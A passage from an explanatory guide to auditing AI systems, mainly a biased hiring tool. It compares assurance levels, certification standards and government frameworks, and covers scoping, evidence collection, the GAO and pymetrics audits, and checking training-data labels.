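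For **reasonable assurance**, the practitioner would obtain the application records, recalculate both rates, trace a sample back to the original applications and test whether anyone could have altered the data. The conclusion is a positive opinion that the statement is correct in all material respects. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence, but not a guarantee.

The assurance level describes how strong the evidence is for a specific claim. A vendor could obtain reasonable assurance that it "tests every release for bias" even if the report includes no test results. The call-centre company would learn more from limited assurance on the selection rates. ISO certificates do not use these levels, so a certificate is not a stronger or weaker form of reasonable assurance.

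### Internal audit

The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, first published an AI auditing framework in 2017 and revised it in 2024. It is based on the institute's "three lines" model, in which managers who build or use a system control its risks, specialists in risk and compliance challenge those managers, and internal auditors examine the work of both groups and report to the board. The framework helps auditors cover governance, management and their own role, but it does not set a test that a model must pass.

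*Time to audit your AI algorithms* (Sandu, Wiersma and Manichand, 2022) applies the three-line idea to algorithms through a list of statements an auditor can verify, one of which is that the organisation checks performance for each subgroup. In its example of a hotel-rating algorithm, the developer compares the algorithm's ratings for cheaper hotels with those on other sites, a separate validator challenges the comparison, and the auditor checks that both did their jobs. The weakness is that an auditor can confirm that a check took place without knowing whether it was right. The paper acknowledges that internal auditors now mostly look "around" the system, and argues that they should also look through it.

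Auditors faced a similar problem when accounting was automated. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes how corporate auditors in the 1950s worked "around the computer", relying on manual procedures. The Equity Funding scandal and a new anti-corruption law in the 1970s finally pushed companies to build controls throughout their accounting systems, which auditors then had to examine directly.

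The paper proposes an internal audit of an AI product before launch, which it calls SMACTR after its five stages:

1. Scoping: the auditors review what the product is for and whom it could harm, and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment.
2. Mapping: they record who built which part, interview the staff, and begin a list of the ways the product could fail, ranked by risk. Safety engineers call this a failure modes and effects analysis.
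3. Artifact collection: they gather the documents on the data, the model and the design decisions, and note what is missing.
4. Testing: they test the product against the risks they ranked highest, including with inputs chosen to make it fail.
5. Reflection: they compare the results with the company's stated principles and draw up a plan for repairs, or recommend dropping the product.

One of the paper's two invented examples is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. Mapping even this seemingly low-stakes system shows that it would work worse for some people with autism and for people from cultures with different habits of smiling in photographs. A high overall accuracy rate could hide this. Mapping the hiring tool would prompt someone to ask what happens to an applicant who scores 55, and so lead them to the setting that sends rejections at midnight.

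Internal auditors have access that outsiders often lack, but their employer can overrule them. They also audit against the employer's own principles, which Raji and colleagues admit that critics find vague. Both clients in the paper are fictional, so it provides no evidence of how often the process catches a real fault.

### How a certified vendor can sell a biased tool

Suppose the hiring tool's vendor holds a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covering "development and supply of recruitment software". The vendor's procedure requires staff to compare selection rates for men and women before each release. If the impact ratio is below 0.8, the product director may still approve the release but must record the reasons and set a review date.

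The test data contain 500 men and 500 women. At the threshold of 60, the tool shortlists 150 men (30%) and 100 women (20%), so the impact ratio is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. The director writes that customers need the release and that recruiters make the final decision, and schedules a review for six months later.

The certification body's auditor includes this release in the sample. The file contains the test, the result, the director's reasons and the review date, as the procedure requires. The auditor may think the reasons are poor and can ask whether the vendor has considered discrimination law. But the standard sets no numerical threshold that the auditor could use to overrule the director, so the vendor keeps its certificate. An auditor using the four-fifths rule as the criterion would fail the tool.

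Both auditors are correct. The certification body examined whether the vendor manages its risks in an orderly way, and the other auditor examined how the tool affects applicants. If the vendor had skipped the comparison, the certification body would have reported a failing, but the vendor could probably have corrected it and kept the certificate.

The vendor's certificate also does not cover how the customer uses the tool. When the call-centre company raises the threshold to 75, the tool shortlists 80 men and 40 women, and the ratio drops to 0.5, even though nothing in the vendor's management system has changed.

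### The case for certifying processes

Raji and colleagues compare an AI system that is technically reliable but causes social harm to a power plant that runs without interruption but pollutes the river. The comparison suggests that auditors should measure social harm and give less weight to the processes for maintaining the system, though defenders of process certification have good counterarguments.

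A bias test covers one version of a tool with one group of applicants. If the vendor retrains the model next month, the 0.67 result is out of date, but the procedure that requires a new test still applies. Hiring an outside auditor for every release would be expensive, and impractical for software that changes weekly.

Outcome audits also need records. A customer's auditor could ask the certified vendor for the 0.67 because it was on file, but an uncertified vendor may never have calculated it. ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, contributed to EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) presents that standard as a way of turning legal requirements into processes that others can verify.

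Limits on outcomes such as error rates would be hard to set in a general standard. An error rate that is tolerable in a photo booth would be unacceptable in child protection, and the hiring example shows that lowering one kind of error can raise another. Someone has to decide which kind of error to reduce for each use, and a process standard at least requires the organisation to record who made that decision and why.

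Defenders also point to aviation and medical devices, where decades of documented design and inspection have made products much safer. Raji and colleagues cite a rate of one commercial airline accident per two million flights. This is the weakest of the arguments as it stands, because aviation also limits outcomes. Raji and colleagues mention a maximum failure rate for critical aircraft systems of one in a billion per hour of use. Aviation is therefore better evidence for combining good processes with a hard limit on outcomes than for relying on processes alone. For the hiring tool, the customer can set such limits by writing an impact ratio and a maximum rate of missed candidates into the contract.

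### Government and industry instruments compared

The first table shows what each instrument examines, and the second shows who carries out the examination and what happens as a result. "Audit offices" refers to the five-country catalogue and the Dutch framework.

| Instrument | Object examined | Data tests | Bias measures | Validity tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | A system and its management | Origin, reliability, representativeness | Organisation's own definition | Components and whole system, against own metrics |
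| Audit offices | An algorithm and its controls | Separate test data, match to population | Differences between groups, no limit | Leakage, current law, repeat of the development work |
| NIST | An organisation's AI risks | Organisation chooses | Organisation evaluates and records | Validity and how far results apply |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | A high-impact federal system | Quality and suitability | Effects on civil rights | Tests before deployment |
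| Canada's directive | An automated decision system | Relevance, accuracy, age | Test for unintended bias | Monitoring of results |
| EU AI Act | A high-risk system | Representativeness, errors, gaps | Search for bias in the data | Declared accuracy, no minimum |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A management system | Controls on quality and provenance | Through risk and impact assessment | Organisation's own procedure |
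| ISO/IEC 5259 | A dataset | Defined measures, no limits | Balance of the data | None for the model |
| ISO/IEC bias documents | A model and its development | Sources of bias | Several group measures, no limits | None |
| EN 18286 | A provider's quality management | Data management procedure | Other standards or own method | Verification and validation procedure |
| ISAE 3000 | A chosen subject or claim | As the criteria require | As the criteria require | As the criteria require |
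| Institute of Internal Auditors | Governance and controls | Whether managers check | Whether managers check | Whether managers check |
| SMACTR | A product before launch | Review of data documents | Tests against company principles | Tests of likely failures |

| Instrument | Evidence kept | Examiner | Level of assurance | Publication | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Documents, tests, interviews | GAO or another auditor | Findings, no set level | Usual for GAO's own audits | Recommendations |
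| Audit offices | Code, documents, interviews | State auditor, independent of the ministry | Findings or an opinion | Usual | Recommendations, or a shortcoming against the minister |
| NIST | Records of measurements | The organisation | None | Optional | None without a contract |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Impact assessment, tests | A colleague outside the project | None | List of uses | Agency stops using the system, unless it grants a waiver |
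| Canada's directive | Questionnaire, peer review | The department, plus peers from Level II | None | Full assessment | Measures within government |
| EU AI Act | Technical file, logs | The provider, or a notified body | Declaration or certificate of conformity | Public register for most listed systems | Fines, once the duties apply |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, assessments, internal audits | Third-party certifier | Certificate of conformity | Certificate only | Correction, suspension or withdrawal |
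| ISO/IEC 5259 and bias documents | Measurements | Anyone | None | Optional | None without a contract |
| EN 18286 | Procedures and records | The provider, or a notified body | Presumption for Article 17 | No separate duty | Provider has to prove compliance another way |
| ISAE 3000 | Practitioner's working papers | Independent practitioner | Limited or reasonable | Client and practitioner agree | Qualified or adverse conclusion |
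| Institute of Internal Auditors | Audit working papers | Employees who report to the board | Internal only | Rare | Report to the board |
| SMACTR | Design history, risk analysis, tests | Employees outside the product team | Internal only | Optional | Repairs, or no launch |

The standards and frameworks for whole systems and organisations all call for a named person in charge, a record of where the data came from, tests before launch and checks afterwards. None of them sets a general limit for bias or accuracy.

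Industry standards can require more independence than government frameworks. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate always requires an assessment by an outside body, while several government rules let an organisation assess itself. But the government rules mostly concern a particular system and its effects on people, which is what an applicant cares about. Public audit offices also usually publish their findings, while certification bodies normally give the full report only to the client.

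The best choice depends on who is using the framework and what they need to know. A government auditor examining a single algorithm can start with the Dutch framework and add GAO's practices if there are doubts about the agency's management. A vendor still building its product can use SMACTR while there is time to change the design, and ISO/IEC 5259 for the vocabulary to describe its data. A vendor preparing to sell in the EU should use EN 18286 for quality management and keep separate evidence on data and accuracy.

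The call-centre company could use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to narrow its list of vendors, provided the certificate's scope covers the hiring tool. Before signing, it should ask for the vendor's latest bias test and have someone repeat the test on its own applicants, at the threshold the company plans to use. If an outside party later needs to rely on the result, the company can commission a reasonable-assurance report on it.

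## Setting the scope and collecting evidence

An auditor who has settled on criteria must next decide exactly what to examine, then obtain evidence that can support a conclusion. The steps come in this order:

1. Find the AI systems the organisation uses.
2. Choose one to audit, according to the harm it could do.
3. Record its version, settings and intended use.
4. Write questions that evidence can answer.
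5. Agree in writing what the auditor may see and publish.
6. Collect the evidence and check it.

An early mistake can undermine the rest of the audit. If the call-centre company leaves the hiring tool off its list of AI systems, nobody will test the tool.

### Finding the systems

Organisations usually compile an inventory of AI systems by asking each department what it uses. The answers depend on what each department counts as AI and how much extra work listing a system would create.

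In a 2024 survey by the Netherlands Court of Audit, 70 government organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. Only 5% of these were in the government's public Algorithm Register, although 167 were still experiments. An auditor who relied only on the register would have missed almost all of the systems.

The organisations also rated the risk of their own systems, most of them as "minimal risk". The court concluded that organisations have an incentive to choose a low rating, because it spares them the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Many of the low ratings may be right, since about two-thirds of the systems mainly serve internal processes, such as converting speech to text. But the organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of their systems. For 35% of the systems in use, they did not know whether the system met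 expectations, in some cases because they had not set any goals. A "minimal risk" rating is therefore a poor reason to leave a system out of an audit if the organisation has not assessed the risk.

New York City has a similar problem. State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli audited the city's AI governance in 2023 and published a follow-up on August 27, 2026. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the city still has no complete inventory of its AI tools, relies on agencies to report their own, and makes some risk assessments voluntary. Smart Cities Dive adds that the city's technology office had only partially implemented each of the three recommendations from 2023, and that people in the city still disagree about what counts as AI. The city replied that its annual report in March listed a record number of tools, which is progress but doesn't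 show that the list is complete.

The wording of a reporting rule can also leave systems out. New York State's inventory rule used to apply to "state entities" and now applies to "state agencies". According to News From The States, the state has not clarified whether bodies such as the Metropolitan Transportation Authority still have to report.

Inventories can also include too much. In September 2022, GAO began an audit of how the Department of Homeland Security uses AI for cybersecurity, and the department's inventory listed two such systems. Ten months later, after interviews and document requests, staff told the auditors that one of the two was not AI, which left only one system to audit. The department's central technology office had reviewed 79 submissions and published 21, but it let each agency within the department decide whether its entries were AI. The office defended the disputed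 entry, saying it met a broad legal definition of AI.

An auditor should therefore draw up a second list from other records, such as invoices, software licences and data protection assessments, and compare the two. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review of how federal agencies buy AI, the auditors searched public inventories and news reports and also asked officials, who in one case suggested a system that was not in the public inventory. They also found a chatbot that a vendor had added to one agency's software for tracking building maintenance, though the agency had never asked for it. At the call-centre company, the personnel department may have bought the hiring tool as "recruitment software" and never thought of it as AI, but the purchase would still appear on an invoice.

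### Choosing a system and recording its version

Which system to audit first depends mainly on how badly a wrong output could hurt someone, how many people it affects, how heavily staff rely on it, and whether the person affected could notice the mistake and have it corrected. Suppose the call-centre company also uses AI to transcribe calls and plan shifts. The transcription software handles far more cases than the hiring tool, but its errors are usually misspelt names. The hiring tool should be audited first because an error can deny someone a job, and the applicant will probably never find out about it.

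The auditor then writes down what "the hiring tool" means for this audit. It might mean version 4.2 of the model, with the threshold at 60, used since January to shortlist applicants for call-centre posts. If the audit is to cover decisions about applicants, the description should also include the software that sends rejections and the recruiters who read the applications. If the vendor updates the model during the audit, the auditor has to keep testing a copy of version 4.2 or repeat the tests that the update affects.

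*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, is a good example of an audit with a narrow scope. They audited pymetrics, a company that scores job applicants on how they play twelve short games. Their conclusions cover only the company's standard product as it was in summer 2020, not later versions or versions customised for particular clients.

### Writing questions that evidence can answer

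To be testable, an audit question needs to specify the measure, the limit, the groups and the period. "Is the hiring tool fair?" is too vague, but an auditor could instead ask, "From January to June, at a threshold of 60, did the tool shortlist women at no less than 80% of the rate for men?"

Wilson and colleagues wrote five questions about pymetrics' claim that its models satisfy the four-fifths rule:

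- Does the code carry out the bias check that the company's documents describe?
- Do the models use demographic data as an input?
- Could someone feed in corrupted or slanted training data and get a biased model past the check?
- Could human error, or a dishonest employee, release a biased model?
- Do the company's assumptions in preparing the data, such as how it fills in missing values, make the check misleading?

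The auditors also listed what they would not examine, including whether pymetrics' games measure abilities that matter for the job. The audit is therefore not evidence that pymetrics picks good employees.

A testable question also needs a rule for unclear results. In *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. They express a requirement as a quantity g that depends on the algorithm f, and the algorithm complies when g(f) ≤ 0. If the vendor's contract lets the hiring tool miss up to 25% of suitable applicants, then g is the tool's miss rate minus 25 percentage points. For unclear results, the auditor can presume that the tool complies unless the evidence shows that it doesn't, or presume that it fails unless the evidence shows that it complies.

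The choice of presumption can decide the outcome. Suppose recruiters read a random sample of applications without seeing the scores and pick out 40 people they would hire. The tool had scored eight of them below 60, a miss rate of 20%. An auditor who presumes compliance passes the tool because there is no evidence of a breach, but one who presumes failure has to ask whether the 20% could be luck. If the true miss rate were 25%, a sample of 40 would contain eight or fewer misses about 30% of the time, so the vendor has not proved its case. With 80 misses among 400 people, the miss rate is the same, but the chance of seeing so few misses falls to about 1%.

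Cen and Alur point out that a presumption of compliance gives a vendor no reason to hand over evidence, because the burden of proof is on the auditor. A customer can shift that burden with a contract that requires the vendor to demonstrate compliance. The auditor should establish which presumption applies before seeing any results.

### Agreeing access and the right to publish

A customer's auditor can seldom see more of a vendor's system than the customer can, and the customer's access rights depend on the contract. GAO's in-depth review of 13 federal AI purchases shows how contracts can block access, but not how often they do, because the purchases were not a representative sample.

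The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) made two of the purchases. One was a tool that helps write plans for reducing disaster risk. FEMA was short of time and used an existing contract, which limited the AI terms it could add, so its officials could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. The other was a tool that assesses storm and flood damage from aerial images. FEMA had not obtained certain data rights, so it could not share the model's outputs with its federal and state partners. An outside auditor working for FEMA could have run into the same limits.

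Access also doesn't help auditors if nobody kept records. FEMA officials noticed that the damage model had trouble telling types of dwellings apart, and expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record, and FEMA renewed the arrangement for another 12 months. FEMA has since retired both tools.

The White House memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22 of April 2025, encourages agencies to test AI before they award a contract and to keep evaluating it afterwards. For independent evaluations, agencies should use test data that the vendor cannot see and that resemble the data in real use. The call-centre company could follow the same advice. Before signing, when it has much more bargaining power, it should secure the right to test the tool on its own applicants, export scores and logs, hear about model updates in advance, and share all of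 this with an auditor. If the vendor later refuses access, the auditor should report that it remains unknown whether the tool works.

The parties should agree on what the auditors can publish before the work starts, since a vendor with bad results has a reason to object to publishing them. In the pymetrics audit, the contract kept only source code, data and internal manuals confidential. The auditors could publish everything else, including unfavourable results, and had the final say on the text. They agreed to give the company 30 days to fix any problem before discussing it publicly, a practice they borrowed from cybersecurity.

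### How much access an audit needs

Black-box access shows an auditor only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box access also includes its internal numerical settings. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and white-box access to crash-testing it and also examining every part. They argue that black-box access is often enough. It shows what the finished model does, reveals little about the vendor's trade secrets, and lets the auditor reuse the same tests when the model changes. An auditor could submit pairs of applications to the hiring tool that are identical except for a gap in employment, and measure how much the gap lowers the score.

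Other material about how the developer built the model answers different questions:

- **Training data** can show that a group is under-represented. They cannot show how the finished model treats that group, because developers can build very different models from the same data.
- **The training procedure** shows what the developer told the model to optimise. Cen and Alur cite Facebook, which gave emotional "reactions" five times the weight of "likes" when it inferred what users wanted to see, and unintentionally amplified emotional content.
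- **The model's structure**, without its learned settings, shows what goes in, what comes out and how the parts connect. For the hiring tool, this would show whether an application passes through a separate sorting stage before it receives a score.

None of these is enough to establish how the finished model behaves. Black-box tests, however, don't show what the developers intended or whether they worked carefully, and give a rejected applicant little help in finding out what went wrong. Cen and Alur also summarise the argument by Casper and colleagues that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, because an auditor with only inputs and outputs cannot study the parts of a system separately, may draw misleading conclusions from tests that are too simple, and cannot suggest how to repair a model that fails.

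The two positions differ less than they appear to, because Cen and Alur also recommend adding limited access to other material. The access an auditor needs depends on the question. An auditor can use black-box tests to establish that the hiring tool penalises career gaps, but needs the training records and the label to find out why, and so to recommend a repair.

### Collecting evidence and judging its strength

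GAO's audit procedures generally have the auditor collect documents, review them or repeat the tests they describe, and interview the people responsible. For the hiring tool, the auditor would request the vendor's test report, recalculate the 25% miss rate from the underlying records, and ask the analyst about any difference. The interview is most useful after the document review, when the auditor knows which answers to check.

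Some kinds of evidence can prove more than others. For a question about how a system behaves, a reasonable ranking from strongest to weakest is:

| Evidence | What it can prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct tests by the auditor | How the tested version responds to chosen inputs | The inputs may not resemble real cases |
| Logs of live use | What the system and staff did in real cases | The organisation controls the logs, which may be incomplete |
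| Data samples | What the records contain, and whether they match the originals | They do not show what the model learned from them |
| Source code | What the software should do, and which checks it enforces | The code in use may differ, and staff may work around it |
| Documents | What the organisation planned, approved or recorded | Practice may differ |
| Interviews | How staff understand their work, and where to look next | Memory and self-interest |

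Which kind of evidence is strongest depends on the question. If the auditor wants to know who approved the threshold of 60, a dated approval is better evidence than any test of the model. Strong findings usually combine several kinds of evidence. The finding about unread applications, for example, needed both the company's policy and its logs. Interviews alone might not have revealed the problem, because the recruiters may believe they follow the policy.

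US government auditing standards require "sufficient, appropriate evidence". Evidence is sufficient when there is enough of it to persuade a knowledgeable reader that the finding is reasonable. It is appropriate when it is relevant to the question, measures what the auditor takes it to measure, and comes from a reliable source. A large amount of evidence does not make up for its being inappropriate. If the audit covers version 4.2 of the hiring tool, a thousand test results from version 3 are not appropriate evidence. A single log entry from version 4.2 is appropriate, but it is not sufficient.

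### When the audited party knows about the test

Cen and Alur observe that people can easily change their behaviour during an audit, and argue that black-box results are guaranteed to match what an AI system does in practice. That guarantee holds only if the auditor tests the system that is in use. A vendor could supply a cleaner copy, recognise the auditor's account and send its queries to a different model, or hand over only its best records. The recruiters could also read every application carefully only while the audit lasts.

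Wilson and colleagues dealt with this partly by keeping their tests secret. pymetrics knew that an audit was taking place, which part of the product it covered, and that the auditors might use invented data. The auditors kept their questions general and did not explain why they needed extra data or technical help. After finishing their analysis, they watched a pymetrics data scientist train, test and release a model, to confirm that the company's everyday process matched the code they had examined.

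These precautions still relied on pymetrics' good faith. The company drew the random sample of past projects itself and provided the computer the auditors used. The auditors had also agreed not to pose as job seekers or clients. A company determined to deceive them could have prepared both the files and the demonstration, though the auditors saw no reason to suspect this.

An auditor who wants stronger protection can ask for a complete list of projects and draw the sample personally. The auditor can also run 200 applications from last month's logs through the copy supplied for the audit and compare the scores with those the applicants received. If 30 of the 200 differ, the copy is probably not the version in use, or some other part of the system has changed. If the law and the contract allow it, the auditor can also submit test applications through ordinary accounts. Logs from the months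 before the audit was announced are better evidence of how the recruiters usually behave than anything they do while the auditor is watching.

### GAO's audit of a Homeland Security tool

Automated PII Detection, the system that remained in GAO's cybersecurity audit, flags personally identifiable information, such as names, email addresses and identification numbers, in reports of cyber threats. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, exchanges these reports with companies and other governments through a larger service that includes the tool. An analyst removes any flagged details that are unrelated to the threat.

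GAO selected 11 practices from its framework to suit this tool and an early stage of AI adoption. The auditors reviewed specifications, workflows and test plans, interviewed officials, and rated how much of each practice the agency could show evidence of following.

| Practice | Rating | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Mostly implemented | No measure of speed, although speed was a goal |
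| Roles and responsibilities | Partially implemented | General project roles, nothing specific to the tool |
| Stakeholder involvement | Fully implemented | |
| Technical specifications | Fully implemented | |
| Compliance with laws | Fully implemented | |
| Data sources | Not implemented | No record of the data used to develop the tool |
| Data reliability | Not implemented | No assessment of those data |
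| Documents on components | Mostly implemented | No proof that the agency had optimised the settings |
| Documents on the whole system | Minimally implemented | No record of test methods before release |
| Human supervision | Fully implemented | |
| Monitoring plan | Partially implemented | The plan covered only the larger service |

The performance ratings show how auditors judge whether evidence is appropriate. CISA supplied screenshots in which a change, such as adding memory, reduced processing time, but GAO could not verify that the screenshots came from work to optimise this tool. CISA also supplied five test reports and seven records of changes. Most of the testing concerned the larger service, and only two of the reports related to the tool. One covered the feature for human review. The other recorded performance tests, but CISA had run them after the tool's release.

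The ratings describe the agency's practices and records, so they do not measure how often the tool misses personal data. "Fully implemented" includes practices that the agency had only "largely" addressed. "Not implemented" means that the agency provided no evidence. CISA's staff may have checked the original data carefully, but an auditor cannot give credit for checks without evidence of them.

GAO's framework calls on agencies to document where a model's data came from and what was done to them. When the auditors asked for this record, CISA had none. Officials said that the data "may have included" invented names, email addresses and Social Security numbers. The staff who had worked on the tool were no longer available, and the agency's policy was to keep records for three years, but the tool was originally developed more than three years earlier. GAO concluded that, without this record,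 CISA could not ensure that the tool's results were consistent and suitable for detecting personal data. It recommended that CISA's director document the sources of the data used to develop the tool, and the department agreed.

By November 2025, GAO had closed all eight of the audit's recommendations as implemented. It closed this one after CISA wrote a design document in January 2025 describing how outside partners submit threat reports in a format the tool can read. The document covers data the tool receives in use, but GAO's closure note does not mention the original development data, which officials had said they could no longer access. GAO similarly closed the recommendation on data reliability after CISA produced a report on measures such as the rate of false detections, which are mostly evidence about the tool's results rather than its data.

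Both documents are useful, and CISA could hardly recreate records that no longer exist. But a reader who saw only "Closed – Implemented" might think the agency had found out what data its staff used to build the tool. None of the eight recommendations addressed the three-year retention policy, which was part of the cause. An auditor who finds the same problem elsewhere should also recommend keeping development records for as long as the system is in use.

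### When the audited firm cooperates and pays

pymetrics gave its auditors far more access than GAO had to the history of the Homeland Security tool. They received source code, internal manuals, project files from seven completed client projects, and the full data for one of them. The cost of this access was a close relationship with the company, which also paid for the audit.

Wilson and colleagues considered working for free, but decided that this would set a precedent that only auditors with other funding could follow, and would exploit the graduate students involved. Instead, pymetrics paid through a grant to Northeastern University, where the auditors worked. It paid in full before it saw the findings, so it could not withhold payment over a bad result. The auditors also published the contract and the budget. An auditor who hopes for more work of this kind still has a reason to please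 the company.

The auditors concluded that pymetrics passed. The code applied the four-fifths rule as documented, the models did not use demographic data as inputs, and attempts to get a biased model past the check failed. The auditors also reported as a weakness that nothing in the software prevented a data scientist from releasing a model without checking it for bias. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors judged reasonable protection.

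The agreed scope probably limited the audit more than the payment did. The auditors agreed in advance not to question pymetrics's choice of the four-fifths rule or examine combined groups, such as Black women. They left out the company's checks on models already in use, and did not examine whether the games predict job performance, which they considered outside their expertise as computer scientists. They could not check directly whether the people in the bias-testing data resembled real job seekers, and relied partly on the company's own study.

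Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics. According to the paper, they contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not write or alter the audit's methods or results. That would have been easier to believe if the two groups had published separately. The audit is good evidence for the specific claim it tested, because the auditors had the code and kept their tests secret. A customer such as the call-centre company would still need someone else to find out whether the tool selects people who can do the job.

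## Checking the training data

Training data can be free of errors and still be unsuitable for its purpose. GAO's *Assessing Data Reliability* (2019), a guide for government auditors on the data they use as evidence, divides reliability into three parts. Data are complete if the relevant records and fields are present, accurate if they match the facts they record, and applicable if they validly measure what the auditor needs to know. GAO later repeated this definition in its AI framework.

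Data that are reliable for one purpose may not be reliable for another. In a 2017 audit of duty-free cigarettes sold near the Mexican border, GAO used records of 18,504 export transactions to examine how shops filed their export information. It did not use them to report the value or quantity of cigarettes sold, because many of the prices were implausibly low. Similarly, the call-centre company's old applications could be complete and accurate evidence of whom its recruiters hired, but not applicable to predicting who will do the job well.

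### What to request and what to test

GAO's AI framework covers data in practices 2.1 to 2.8. The questions, the records and many of the tests below come from practices 2.1 to 2.7, while practice 2.8 covers security and privacy. GAO does not define what counts as failure, so the last column lists warning signs for an auditor of the hiring tool.

| Check (GAO practice) | Question | Record to request | Test | Sign of failure |
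|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance (2.1) | Where did the data come from, and who changed them? | Provenance record, data dictionary | Follow some records from source to training file | Nobody can explain a step |
| Completeness (2.2) | Which records or answers are missing? | Record counts, reliability assessment | Compare totals with the source, count blanks and duplicates | An office supplied only the people it hired |
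| Accuracy (2.2) | Do entries match the originals? | Training records and original applications | Trace a random sample back | Frequent errors, or errors concentrated in one group |
| Representativeness (2.2, 2.3) | Do the records resemble the people the tool assesses? | Group counts for training data and recent applicants | Compare shares and numbers | A group common among applicants is rare in the data |
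| Labels (2.1, 2.3) | Who assigned the labels, and by what rules? | Labelling instructions and code | Have people relabel a random sample | Checkers often disagree with the labels or each other |
| Variables (2.4) | Why does the model use each variable? | List of variables kept and dropped, with reasons | Try to predict sex or age from the variables kept | The prediction is usually right |
| Synthetic or imputed data (2.5) | Which values did the vendor invent or fill in? | Original and altered files, method used | Hide known values, fill them in and compare | Large errors, or larger ones for one group |
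| Live data (2.6, 2.7) | Do incoming data still resemble the training data? | Samples from different periods | Compare blanks, formats and group shares | The company changed its questionnaire without telling the vendor |

### Tracing records to their source

Many developers record provenance in a datasheet, a document proposed by Timnit Gebru and colleagues that describes why and how someone collected a dataset, how they processed it and how others should use it. A datasheet is the developer's own account, so the auditor should test it. For the hiring tool, the auditor could pick 20 training records and follow each one from the original application through every export and conversion. If some came from another client of the vendor, the auditor needs to check that client's records separately.

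Data that several organisations have repackaged are harder to trace. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) describes how legal and AI experts traced the sources and licences of 1,858 datasets in 44 collections. Developers use these collections to fine-tune existing models, which means training them further on selected examples. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the experts documented licensing and attribution problems across widely used collections. A vendor that relies on such a collection may not know what it has permission to use.

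Software can test a whole file for completeness and obvious errors. GAO's tests include comparing the number of records with the organisation's own total and looking for blanks, duplicates, values outside the permitted range and dates in an impossible order. Some duplicates are deliberate. The training text in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, contains documents that earlier curators repeated two to seven times because of their quality. An auditor who finds duplicates should ask whether the developer intended and recorded them.

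Other errors appear only when the auditor compares the file with the original documents. Tracing entries in the file back to the originals reveals wrong entries and people who should not be there. The auditor can find missing records only by starting from the originals and checking whether each one is in the file. Suppose the auditor draws 100 applications from one office's archive, of which 20 led to a hire. If the training file contains all 20 of those but only 12 of the 80 rejected applications, the office sent the vendor mainly its successful applications.

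### A label check on 300 records

To estimate how many labels are wrong, the auditor draws 300 of the 8,000 training records at random. Two people look up what the recruiters decided in each case, without seeing the label, and a third settles any disagreement. They find 12 wrong labels, an estimated error rate of 4%.

Another sample of 300 would probably give a slightly different figure. The 95% interval, which allows for this, runs from about 2.3% to 6.9%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95 times in 100. Across the 8,000 records, the estimate is 320 wrong labels, and the interval runs from about 180 to 550. The calculation uses the Wilson score formula, where p is the error rate in the sample, n is the sample size and z is 1.96:

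[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The auditor should then look at which labels are wrong. Suppose the sample contains 60 people labelled "hired" and 240 labelled "not hired", and all 12 errors are "not hired" labels on people who turned down an offer. The recruiters therefore chose 72 people, the kind the tool is supposed to find, and 17% of them have the wrong label, compared with 4% of the whole sample. GAO accepts errors that would not make a reasonable, informed person doubt the finding. By that test, these labels might be good enough for counting who joined the company, but not for training the tool.

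A group can have a high error rate even if a small sample of its records contains no errors. Suppose the auditor also checks 30 records of applicants aged 50 or over and finds no errors. If 10% of the group's labels were wrong, the chance of all 30 being right would be about 4% (0.9³⁰). The sample is good evidence against error rates above 10%, but the true rate could easily be 8%, twice the overall estimate.

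As a rule of thumb, if a sample of n records contains no errors, the upper limit on the true error rate is about 3 ÷ n. Bringing the limit down to 1% takes about 300 records. If a group has only a few hundred records, the auditor may as well check them all.

### Label errors in widely used datasets

The best-known measurement of label errors is *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), which examined ten popular test sets. An algorithm flagged labels that were probably wrong, and five paid online workers reviewed each flagged item, or a sample of the flagged items in the two largest sets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers supported it. The workers confirmed 51% of the flags. Nobody checked the items that the algorithm had not flagged, so the error rates are minimums.

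Later checks used other methods. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) describes a human review of random samples of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to recalculate the answers in MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical risk scores. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) used a language model to relabel CT-RATE, a collection of chest scans, from the radiologists' written reports.

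| Dataset | Contents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 handwritten digits | 15 wrong labels (0.15%) |
| ImageNet validation set | 50,000 photographs | 2,916 wrong labels (5.8%) |
| QuickDraw | 50 million sketches | About 10% wrong |
| All ten sets that Northcutt and colleagues examined | Images, text and audio | At least 3.3% wrong on average |
| MMLU | Exam questions | About 6.5% of questions faulty, but 57% of those sampled in virology |
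| MedCalc-Bench | 1,047 test questions | At least 27% of answers probably wrong or impossible to calculate |
| CT-RATE | 439,812 labels | 3.6% differed from the new labels |

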